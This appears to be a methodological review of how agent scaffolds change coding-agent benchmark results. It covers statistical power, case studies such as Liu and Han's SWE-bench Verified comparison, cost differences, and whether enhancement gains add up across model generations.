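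The same test can establish little with 45 tasks. If the scaffolds were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same one 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. At the disagreement rate in the study, 45 tasks produce about six disagreements, so nearly all would have to favour the same scaffold to establish a difference. With 447 tasks, a single run of each scaffold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 3,000 tasks, because halving the detectable difference requires four times as many.

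More runs per task also help, but only up to a point. Miller separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise from the choice of benchmark questions. Repetition reduces only the noise in the answers. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference. These estimates hold the benchmark's 500 tasks fixed, so they apply to which scaffold is better on this benchmark. A claim about bug fixing in general needs more evidence.

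An equivalence test can show that two scaffolds perform about equally well. A result that isn't statistically significant can't show this, because a small test can miss a real difference. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −4 to +1 shows equivalence, but with an interval from −20 to +10, either scaffold could still be much better. The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two scaffolds are equivalent within a wide enough margin.

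### The Shandong University study

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, applied most of this procedure to SWE-bench Verified. They removed eight tasks whose tests needed a public website, which left 492. Of these, 45 take a person more than an hour, and the other 447 are easier. In the first version, from October 2026, they tested five models in all three scaffolds on the hard tasks, and tested two of the five, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, on the easier tasks as well. They also ran Claude Opus 5 as a reference point, but only in Claude Code. In a November revision, they added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 in all three scaffolds.

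In the first set of tests on the hard tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning an unchanged setup also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 22%. Without Claude Opus 5, which was unusually consistent, the rerun figure is 16%.

Liu and Han also checked whether differences between scaffolds repeated across runs. In 12 cases, the same two scaffolds got different results on the same task in each of two runs. The same scaffold did better both times in 5 of these cases, and the better scaffold changed in the other 7. Most of the differences therefore look like chance, although 12 cases are too few to rule out that a few tasks suit one scaffold better.

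On the 447 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were equivalent within 5 points. The 90% interval for Claude Code's lead was −4.7 to +1.1 points with Qwen3.6 and −3.7 to +1.0 points with Qwen3.8. Neither result establishes equivalence within 3 points, so a small advantage for mini-SWE-agent remains possible.

With Qwen3.8, OpenCode solved 312 of these tasks, compared with 347 for Claude Code and 353 for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points is too large for chance to explain easily. In 33 attempts, the model was still reasoning when it reached OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens for a single reply, and the attempt failed. Claude Code had replies cut off in 52 attempts, but it asked the model to continue, and only one of those attempts failed because of the cutoff. Excluding the tasks where an attempt hit a limit cuts OpenCode's deficit roughly in half.

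To test this explanation, Liu and Han gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, and reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, mostly because a reply was cut off. The modified version passed 63.4% of the time, but the original version passed 58.5% when rerun on the same tasks. The overlong reasoning usually didn't happen again, so most of the recovery came from having another try. In a separate test on 73 tasks, raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The limit probably explains part of the deficit, but these tests don't show how much.

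The deficit also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. This is the largest of 21 differences that Liu and Han calculated on those tasks, so luck probably inflated it. On the larger set, the lead was 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second run's lead would have been statistically significant on its own, but the lead across both runs was not.

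Liu and Han found no clear difference between the scaffolds on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, where they tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's own scaffold, which they also tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, as many as Claude Code, and cost slightly more than any of the other three scaffolds.

On some models, costs differed much more between scaffolds than pass rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt at a hard task cost 1.81 yuan in Claude Code, 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.56 in OpenCode. OpenCode solved slightly fewer tasks than Claude Code, but its cost per solved task was less than a third of Claude Code's.

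These differences come mainly from the input, because a scaffold sends the whole transcript again at every turn. If the first call contains a tokens and each turn adds g more, the total input over S turns, without compaction, is roughly

$$Sa+\tfrac{1}{2}gS^2$$

A long set of instructions raises the cost of a run, and so do extra turns, because each turn processes the growing transcript again. Claude Code's first call to GLM-5.3-Flash contained about 17,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for mini-SWE-agent, and the two took a similar number of turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 turns and Claude Code took 104. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest scaffold, processed the most tokens in that case, and the two cost almost the same. A scaffold that is cheap with one model may therefore not be cheap with another.

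### Errors and their direction

Several controls in the procedure guard against errors that bias a scaffold's result in a predictable direction. The examples below show how large these errors can be, though the estimates based on 45 tasks are rough.

| Error | Effect on the scaffold's result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can look up the published fix | Looks better | In Liu and Han's audit, 96% of attempts that fetched the fix passed, against 71% of those that never used the network |
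| One scaffold reasons more by default | Usually looks better | Turning off thinking cost Qwen3.6 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but made no clear difference in the other two |
| The evaluator excludes attempts that ran out of context | Looks better | Claude Code's 7-point lead over mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with Qwen3.8 disappeared |
| The evaluator retries only failed tasks with the new version | Looks better | Unmodified OpenCode passed 58.5% of the time on tasks it had failed before |
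| The developer reports the best of several runs | Looks better | One of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups averaged 23.9% over ten runs, with a best run of 26.4% |
| Runs that broke the rules still count | Looks better | Ten of 312 runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores |
| The adapter is incomplete | Looks worse | Dickson reports a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, using the same model |
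| A tool needs the network to install itself | Usually looks worse | Without its search program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6 but 2 points higher with Qwen3.8 |
| One scaffold has less time | Looks worse if attempts run out of time | More time ended all 12 of OpenCode's timeouts, but it solved only one more task over two runs |
| The token budget is too tight | Looks worse if it writes more | With a cap of about 7,900 output tokens, mini-SWE-agent's pass rate fell from 83% to 34%, and Claude Code's from 83% to 54% |

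## How much scaffold design changes results

In published comparisons that change only the scaffold, scores differ by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 50. Liu and Han found Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent equivalent to within 5 points, which is towards the low end. Most of the variation seems to depend on whether every scaffold in a comparison worked properly and how much room the tasks left for one scaffold to do better than another.

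### Comparisons with large differences

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve in full. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a scaffold that adds context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

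*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best and worst scaffolds for the same model were up to 19.4 points apart, while the best and worst Claude models in the same scaffold were 22.8 points apart. These ranges depend on what people submitted, since one old model or one weak scaffold can widen them.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects further examples from leaderboards and company reports. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI. On a 50-task version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively.

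In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) summarise a preregistered comparison by Starace, which tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Changing the scaffold changed the same model's score by up to 28 points. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing their analysis after they see the results, but 28 points is still the largest difference for any of the five models.

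Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran a more systematic test. They gave seven general-purpose scaffolds the same 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages, with the same task prompt and a one-hour limit per task. They tested each scaffold with three models, ran every combination three times and averaged the results. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, and GenericAgent came last.

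| Model | GenericAgent | Hermes Agent | Difference | Difference without GenericAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |

The last column also leaves out a modified version of GenericAgent. GenericAgent alone accounts for about half of each range, and it was the cheapest of the seven scaffolds. Running all 350 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $12 in GenericAgent and $36 in Hermes Agent.

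Switching scaffolds can also help one model and hurt another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also tested Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding agents. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the open-source scaffold OpenHands and 19 in another scaffold, pi. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in pi.

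Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They built a minimal, an improved and a full scaffold, and ran three models twice in each on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within a scaffold. However, the comparison favours the scaffold, because they chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and a minimal scaffold that could not retry failed tool calls or shorten a long transcript. They acknowledge the narrow choice of models and restrict their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability.

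### Comparisons with small differences

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on a larger test. It ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, pi and OpenCode on 642 bug-fixing tasks, once each.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an agent succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task.

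The 0.3% figure understates how much scaffolds mattered, because a factor can change pass rates substantially and still explain little of the variance in pass-or-fail results. Suppose half of all attempts use a scaffold that passes 60% of the time and half use one that passes 40%. Each pass rate is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is $0.1^2=0.01$. The variance of all the outcomes is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The scaffold therefore explains 4% of the variance, even though it changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

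In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the average pass rate was about 94%, so the total variance was about 0.057. Scaffolds accounted for 0.3% of that variance, which means they typically deviated from the average by 1.3 points. Models accounted for 2.7%, or 3.9 points. Models therefore mattered about three times as much as scaffolds, and nearly all of the difference between models came from Inkling, the weakest of the three. The same conversion for Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives about 4.3 points for scaffolds and 1.5 for models. Whether models or scaffolds seem to matter more can therefore depend on which ones a study tests.

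Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose, another open-source agent, using two models and 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. This result is only weak evidence that the scaffolds were equally good. For Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, the 95% interval ran from an 18-point deficit for Goose to no difference. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, including shared instructions for debugging and testing, which removed one way scaffolds normally differ.

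OpenCode reportedly used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this ratio is doubtful. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold that resends its instructions and the transcript every turn would be very unlikely to use so few. Goose reports only a single total, while OpenCode's count includes cached input, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

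The strongest evidence that scaffolds have a small effect comes from tasks outside software engineering. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. It used the same three scaffolds as Vats and Golev, with three runs of each. Across the scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. Running time differed much more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and 30 in OpenHands.

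For most tasks, the score is an average over more than 100 grading criteria, so one serious error lowers it by only a few points. A pass-or-fail test of the same work could show larger differences. Even so, repeated runs gave similar scores, and none of the three scaffolds is likely to have had a serious fault on these tasks.

### Broken basics

One of the largest differences comes from how the model submits its patch, which hardly counts as scaffold design. Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to their benchmark in two ways. With a bare adapter, the model had to write its patch as text in the exact format the grading software accepts. With the full adapter, it edited the files, and the benchmark software generated the patch from those edits. With GLM 5.1 in both cases, the bare version solved 19.3% of tasks and the full version solved 71.2%, close to the scores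 that Dickson reports.

The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the bare version's patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. About 62% of the patches it could apply solved the task. So most of the 52-point gap reflects badly formatted patches rather than worse bug fixing. According to Li and colleagues, output in the wrong form was also the largest class of failure in *Harness-Bench* (2026), and weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

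A missing time limit on commands is a less obvious fault. One of Li and colleagues' tasks required Kimi K3 to move a text box in an image. In both pi and openJiuwen, an agent framework, the model ran the image editor GIMP with a script that never told it to quit, so GIMP hung. Pi has no default time limit for commands, so the model received no further output and the attempt failed when its 40 minutes ran out. OpenJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then identified the missing instruction, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed.

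Across two of the benchmarks, 34 attempts in pi ended while waiting for a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 attempts, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

These faults help explain why the best scaffold varies by model. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in pi, so the lack of a default limit had little effect on it, and it scored best in pi on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi K3 made more of the kind of errors that openJiuwen catches, and it scored best in openJiuwen on all three.

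Small models depend even more on such safeguards. Wang and Huang built Mingbird, a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. With a Gemma model of about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.82 out of 1, while the best of three existing scaffolds scored 0.27. In the existing scaffolds, 53 of the model's 54 attempts stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang tested their own product on tasks they had written, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

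Their experiment with Mingbird's separate parts is more informative. The scaffold checks that the required files exist and work before it accepts that a task is finished. Switching off five of its six interventions at this stage lowered the average score by 0.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25) on 18 tasks that weren't used in the design. Putting the same instructions in the prompt didn't make up the difference.

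By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* fixed many basic problems before comparing scaffolds. It repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks and added missing system packages where pi or OpenCode wouldn't install. It also reran failed attempts that had timed out or hit a server fault, which helps whichever scaffold has more of these problems. The small differences it found are therefore between working scaffolds, on tasks that an agent can solve.

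### Little room for improvement

High scores also shrank the differences between scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. When a model already solves 96% of tasks, a better scaffold can add at most 4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in pi, a difference of 22 points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. But the scaffold made little difference for GLM-5.3, which solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold. Inkling's 22-point difference is probably exaggerated, because it is the largest of several measured on a small set of tasks.

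The same reasoning is grounds for caution about the shrinking differences between scaffolds on Claw-SWE-Bench. The scaffolds' scores were closest with the two stronger models, but those models also left less room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

### Chance

Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs and found a 24-point difference, which is far too large to be noise. Repeating runs doesn't always reveal a difference, as Lau and colleagues found when they also ran everything three times. Chance matters more for claims about rankings.

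With one run of each of Li and colleagues' 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 9 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower in pi than in OpenHands. That is three standard errors, so the drop is probably real, although it is one of many comparisons. But Claude's 8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands could easily be luck. The results therefore show that Claude did much worse than GPT in pi, but not that changing the scaffold reverses their ranking, because Claude may not be better than GPT in OpenHands.

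Zhang and colleagues found that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. If the three models were equally good, about half of the comparisons would show a swap by chance, so six of nine is close to what chance would produce among models this similar. The gains from the minimal to the full scaffold are more convincing because all three models improved at each step.

### The type of task

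Task type alone doesn't explain how much the scaffold changes results. Claw-SWE-Bench and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* both consist of real bugs that an agent has to fix, but scaffolds differed by at least 10 points with every model on Claw-SWE-Bench and made almost no difference with two of the three models on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Outside coding, the differences were up to 28 points on GAIA and at most 2 on the banking tasks.

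Task type seems to affect which scaffold is best. In Li and colleagues' study, the best scaffold for four of the five models changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best with openJiuwen on every benchmark, but its advantage varied by subject. Kimi K3 scored 25 points higher with openJiuwen than with pi on 19 life-science tasks, but 2 points lower on 18 tasks in computing and mathematics. Hu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that a complex scaffold helps more with some kinds of software task than with others.

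### Models trained in one scaffold

A developer can train a model in its own scaffold, and the model may then do worse with unfamiliar tools. This could explain part of the 14 to 16 points Grok 4 gained in xAI's scaffold and part of Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI designed the added features. But a developer also knows its own model well and has more reason to polish the scaffold, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of training from that of good engineering.

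Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a large general effect. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on the third. Codex trailed the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra by 2 to 5 points on all three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Polar, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train models inside existing scaffolds. Training raised one model's score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, but by 22.6 points in Codex. This would be expected if the model had already learned to use Qwen Code but had to learn Codex. Familiarity can therefore matter a lot for a particular model and scaffold, even though a developer's own scaffold isn't reliably the best choice.

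| Comparison | Difference between scaffolds | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with a bare and a full adapter | 52 points | Patches in the wrong format |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 37 points | Better context management, perhaps helped by training |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands and pi | 27 points | Uncertain; missing safeguards may contribute, and chance may exaggerate it |
| Seven scaffolds on Claw-SWE-Bench | 10 to 24 points | One weak but cheap scaffold for about half, real design differences for the rest |
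| Zhang and colleagues' three scaffolds | 8.5 to 13 points | A minimal scaffold without retries or error recovery |
| Vats and Golev's three scaffolds | 0 to 8 points | Similar prompts, and too few tasks to detect a moderate difference |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 0.9 to 7.5 points | Repaired tasks, working scaffolds and scores near 100% |
| *BankerToolBench* | 0.3 to 2.2 points | Working scaffolds, and failures that depend more on knowledge of banking |

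The last explanation has some direct support. When Lau and colleagues added banking knowledge and formatting guidance to the prompts, scores rose significantly.

### Scaffolds that models improve

A scaffold is ordinary software, so a model can rewrite it. In Meta-Harness, a model proposes changes to the scaffold's code and uses the results on a set of tasks to guide its next changes. Zheng and colleagues applied it to GenericAgent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposing the changes. Pass rates rose by 2.8 points with GLM 5.1, 3.4 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.6 with Qwen 3.6-flash.

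These gains are probably inflated, because Meta-Harness improved the scaffold on the same 350 tasks that Zheng and colleagues used to score it. They followed the original Meta-Harness experiment in doing so, and they warn against treating the result as a fair comparison. Even with this advantage, the improved scaffold scored below the five unrelated scaffolds with every model. With GLM 5.1, it also cost $190 to run, compared with $86 for the original scaffold.

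Zhang and colleagues cite a larger gain from another automatic method, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. They say its improvements carry over to other model families, but *VeRO*, which covers 105 attempts at automatic improvement on five benchmarks, found only weak transfer between models. Manual tuning can also transfer poorly. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, raised one model from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing its scaffold, but the tuned scaffold scored lower with a different model.

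The faults that Li and colleagues found may explain the mixed results. A default time limit should help any model that forgets to set one, whereas a workaround for one model's habitual mistake may be useless or harmful to another. An automatic method that tests changes with only one model can't distinguish these two kinds of change. A convincing test would score the final scaffold on new tasks and with models not used in the search.

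### What a score shows when only the model is named

A leaderboard score listed with only a model's name shows that some setup with that model reached the score. A better scaffold may score higher. The listed score may also be unfairly high. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their task environments still contained the project's later history, including the correct fix. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw by 8 points.

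Working scaffolds mostly differ by less than about 10 points in these comparisons, and occasionally by 15, so a smaller gap between two models run in different scaffolds doesn't show which model is better. On a leaderboard for the original SWE-bench Pro, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, a bigger difference than the one between the first and sixth models. A gap of 30 points is more likely to reflect the models, unless one of the scaffolds was broken. Many empty answers, unusable patches or attempts that ended within minutes would suggest a broken scaffold.

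If every model ran in the same scaffold, the ranking is valid for that scaffold, but it may still be unfair to a model that needs safeguards the scaffold lacks. For example, Kimi K3 needed safeguards that OpenHands lacked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists each model with its scaffold and reasoning effort in its main results. Most Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and the others in mini-SWE-agent, so the results rank these combinations rather than the models alone.

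Zhang and colleagues propose publishing every score with a "Harness Card" that describes the available tools, the limits on steps and time, how the scaffold shortens the transcript, when it retries or stops, and how it checks the result. To compare models, they accept either a single disclosed scaffold for every model or a test that varies both the models and the scaffolds. The smallest such test runs two models in each of two scaffolds on the same tasks. Its four scores show whether one model leads in both scaffolds, if there are enough tasks and runs to measure the difference.

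Prices should be reported with the same details. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in the pi scaffold and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, where it solved fewer tasks. A budget based on one of these figures could be wrong by a factor of four if the model were run in the other scaffold.

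## Whether gains add up and how they change with stronger models

On a log-linear curve, the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of two enhancements can be multiplied only if their percentage-point gains add up. Suppose ten times more compute adds 10 points on a benchmark. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 then adds 7 points on its own, and one with a CEG of 10 adds 10 points. A model with both is as good as a plain model trained with 50 times the compute only if the two enhancements together add 17 points.

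Whether they do depends on which tasks each one solves. In these invented cases, the plain model always solves 40 of 100 tasks.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | CEG of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add up | 40 | 47 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| Gains overlap | 40 | 47 | 50 | 52 | About 16 |
| A needs B | 40 | 40 | 50 | 57 | 50 |

Gains add up if enhancements A and B help the model solve different tasks. They overlap if either one alone would be enough for some tasks, as when a calculator and a step-by-step prompt prevent the same arithmetic mistakes. A then adds 7 points to the plain model's score but only 2 points, a CEG of about 1.6, to the score of a model that already has B.

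An enhancement that depends on another adds nothing by itself. For example, an instruction to run the project's tests can't help with the 29 February bug until the model has a tool that runs them. If the instruction alone has a CEG of 1 and the tool alone has a CEG of 10, multiplying them gives 10, which is lower than the gain from using both.

Published CEGs are especially risky to multiply together because they come from different models and benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues calculate each CEG at the scale of the original experiment and leave open how much enhancements improve performance when combined. Even for a single pair of enhancements, the combined gain can depend on the benchmark. Majority voting multiplied Minerva's fitted CEG by about 700 on MATH but by only 1.2 on GSM8K.

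### Testing a combination

A factorial test runs all four versions (neither, A, B and both) on the same tasks with the same model. The interaction is the part of the combined gain that the separate gains don't account for:

$$I=P_{AB}-P_A-P_B+P_0$$

The interaction is 0 in the table's first case, −5 when the gains overlap and +7 when A needs B. If the four scores are independent, its standard error is twice that of a single score, or about 4.5 points with 500 tasks and a pass rate near 50%. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a gain of the same size.

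A negative interaction can also appear because scores have a maximum. If the plain model already solves 90 of 100 tasks, gains of 7 and 10 points can't add up to 17, because only 10 points are left. It is better to run the test on tasks of medium difficulty.

Testing every combination takes 32 versions for five enhancements and 64 for six, because each added enhancement doubles the number. A smaller plan tests the model with no enhancements, with each one alone, with all of them together, and with the full set minus each one in turn. That takes 12 versions for five enhancements. If an enhancement helps alone but removing it from the full set doesn't lower performance, the others already provide the same gain.

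AlphaCode's developers tested six techniques cumulatively, adding them one after another and keeping each one. The share of problems solved by the one-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques produced most of the rise, and some steps added nothing, including the final selection step. Davidson and colleagues estimate the CEG of the whole set at about 6, which is what six techniques with a CEG of only 1.35 each would give if their gains multiplied.

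A cumulative test measures the total gain properly, but the gain credited to each technique depends on the order in which techniques are added. A technique that added nothing late in the sequence might have helped if it had come before another that fixed the same failures. A selection step may also add more when it has more candidates to choose from.

### Five scaffold components

Hu and colleagues tested a combination of scaffold components on ProgramBench, whose 200 tasks ask an agent to rebuild a program from scratch. The agent gets the program's documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. They started from mini-SWE-agent and added five kinds of component, including subagents, which they tested in two versions. A subagent is a separate session that starts with an empty history and does part of the job for the main agent. The table gives the change in score from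 each component alone.

| Component | What it adds | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | Sessions that study the program's behaviour, compare outputs and review the result | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Tool registry | Dedicated tools to read, write, edit and find files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Skills | Written procedures that the model loads when it needs them | Gain | Larger gain |
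| Planning | A short task list that the model keeps up to date | Small gain | Small gain |
| General subagents | Sessions for requirements, design, coding, testing and repair | Loss | Loss |
| Context compression | Shorter tool outputs and summaries of old history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All together | | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The combined gains are probably not due to chance. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found that, with another model, two identical runs on a ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. Over 200 tasks, differences of that size would mostly cancel and leave an error of less than a point.

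It is much harder to tell whether the components overlap. With Qwen, the gains from the task-specific subagents and the tool registry add up to 10.5 points, more than the 7.37 gained with the full set. But the full set also includes context compression, which lowered the score, and counting that loss brings the sum down to 5.6. The other three components, two that help and one that hurts, could put the total above or below 7.37. Hu and colleagues ran 8 of the 64 possible combinations with each model. The most useful missing run is the full set without the harmful components.

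Input token counts are one sign of an interaction. Compression alone cut Qwen's input tokens by 54%, probably losing requirements and debugging notes that the model still needed. The full set, which also includes compression, used 16% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent. Subagents may keep the main transcript short, so that compression does less damage, but nobody has tested this.

The full set closed about four fifths of the gap between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code. It seems to help mainly by correcting how much the agent investigates. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, Qwen ran the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. With the full set, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding a calendar program, it looked at the original 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and 45 times with the full set, and its score rose from 62% to 75%.

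### Two accounts of what happens as models improve

On one account, enhancements make up for a model's weaknesses, so their gains fade as models improve. On the other, only a capable model can make good use of an enhancement, so the gains grow. Both can be true, because a gain depends on how often the plain model fails and on how many of those failures the enhancement fixes. If p is the plain pass rate and u is the net share of failures fixed, then

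$$\text{gain}=(1-p)\,u$$

A stronger model always has a smaller 1 − p. The accounts disagree about u.

Hu and colleagues found support for each account on different tasks. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much fuller scaffold. The benchmarks were 300 issues from the original SWE-bench Pro, 70 ProgramBench tasks, and all 54 GitTaskBench tasks, in which an agent must work out how to do a practical job with an existing code project. They also compared results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

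On issue repair, the gains from scaffolding shrank with the stronger model. On the leaderboard, OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5.5 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain shrank partly because the stronger model left fewer failures to fix, and partly because OpenHands fixed a smaller share of them (16%, down from 29%). Another scaffold, listed as "Tools", fixed almost the same share with both models, so nearly all of the drop in its gain came from having fewer failures to fix.

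On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. With 300 tasks, a drop of that size could be chance, although the lead narrowed gradually across the five Qwen models. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and led by only 0.6 points with V4-Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* later repaired or removed most of the benchmark's tasks, so some of the narrowing may come from tasks that no scaffold could solve.

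Larger and more open-ended tasks gave the opposite result. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode scored 8.8 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it had made little difference for either model on issue repair. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

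A bug fix usually changes a few functions, but a whole program can run to tens of thousands of lines, which gives a scaffold more to organise. Hu and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained models specifically on issue repair. ProgramBench is both harder and newer, so the results can't separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity. Hu and colleagues also ran every model without extended reasoning, which may have left more for the scaffold to do.

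There is less evidence from outside coding. Starace, who compared scaffolds on GAIA, had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the opposite happened, with the most capable model gaining the most on the harder questions.

By contrast, micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, plotted results that the company Ramp had published for 13 models, each tested in its own scaffold and in a generic one. More capable models tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold, but the trend just missed statistical significance and explained only 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, though they had almost the same score on the intelligence index used for the plot.

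### Parallel subagents over three model generations

Lyu and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to compare a single agent with one that could start as many as 20 subagents at once. They tested three generations of the same model family on ProgramBench. Scores are the share of hidden tests passed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain from subagents, 30 random tasks | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
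| Median gain, the 10 hard tasks among them | 2.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Single agent's mean score, 16 hard tasks | 56.4 | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Mean gain from subagents, 16 hard tasks | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
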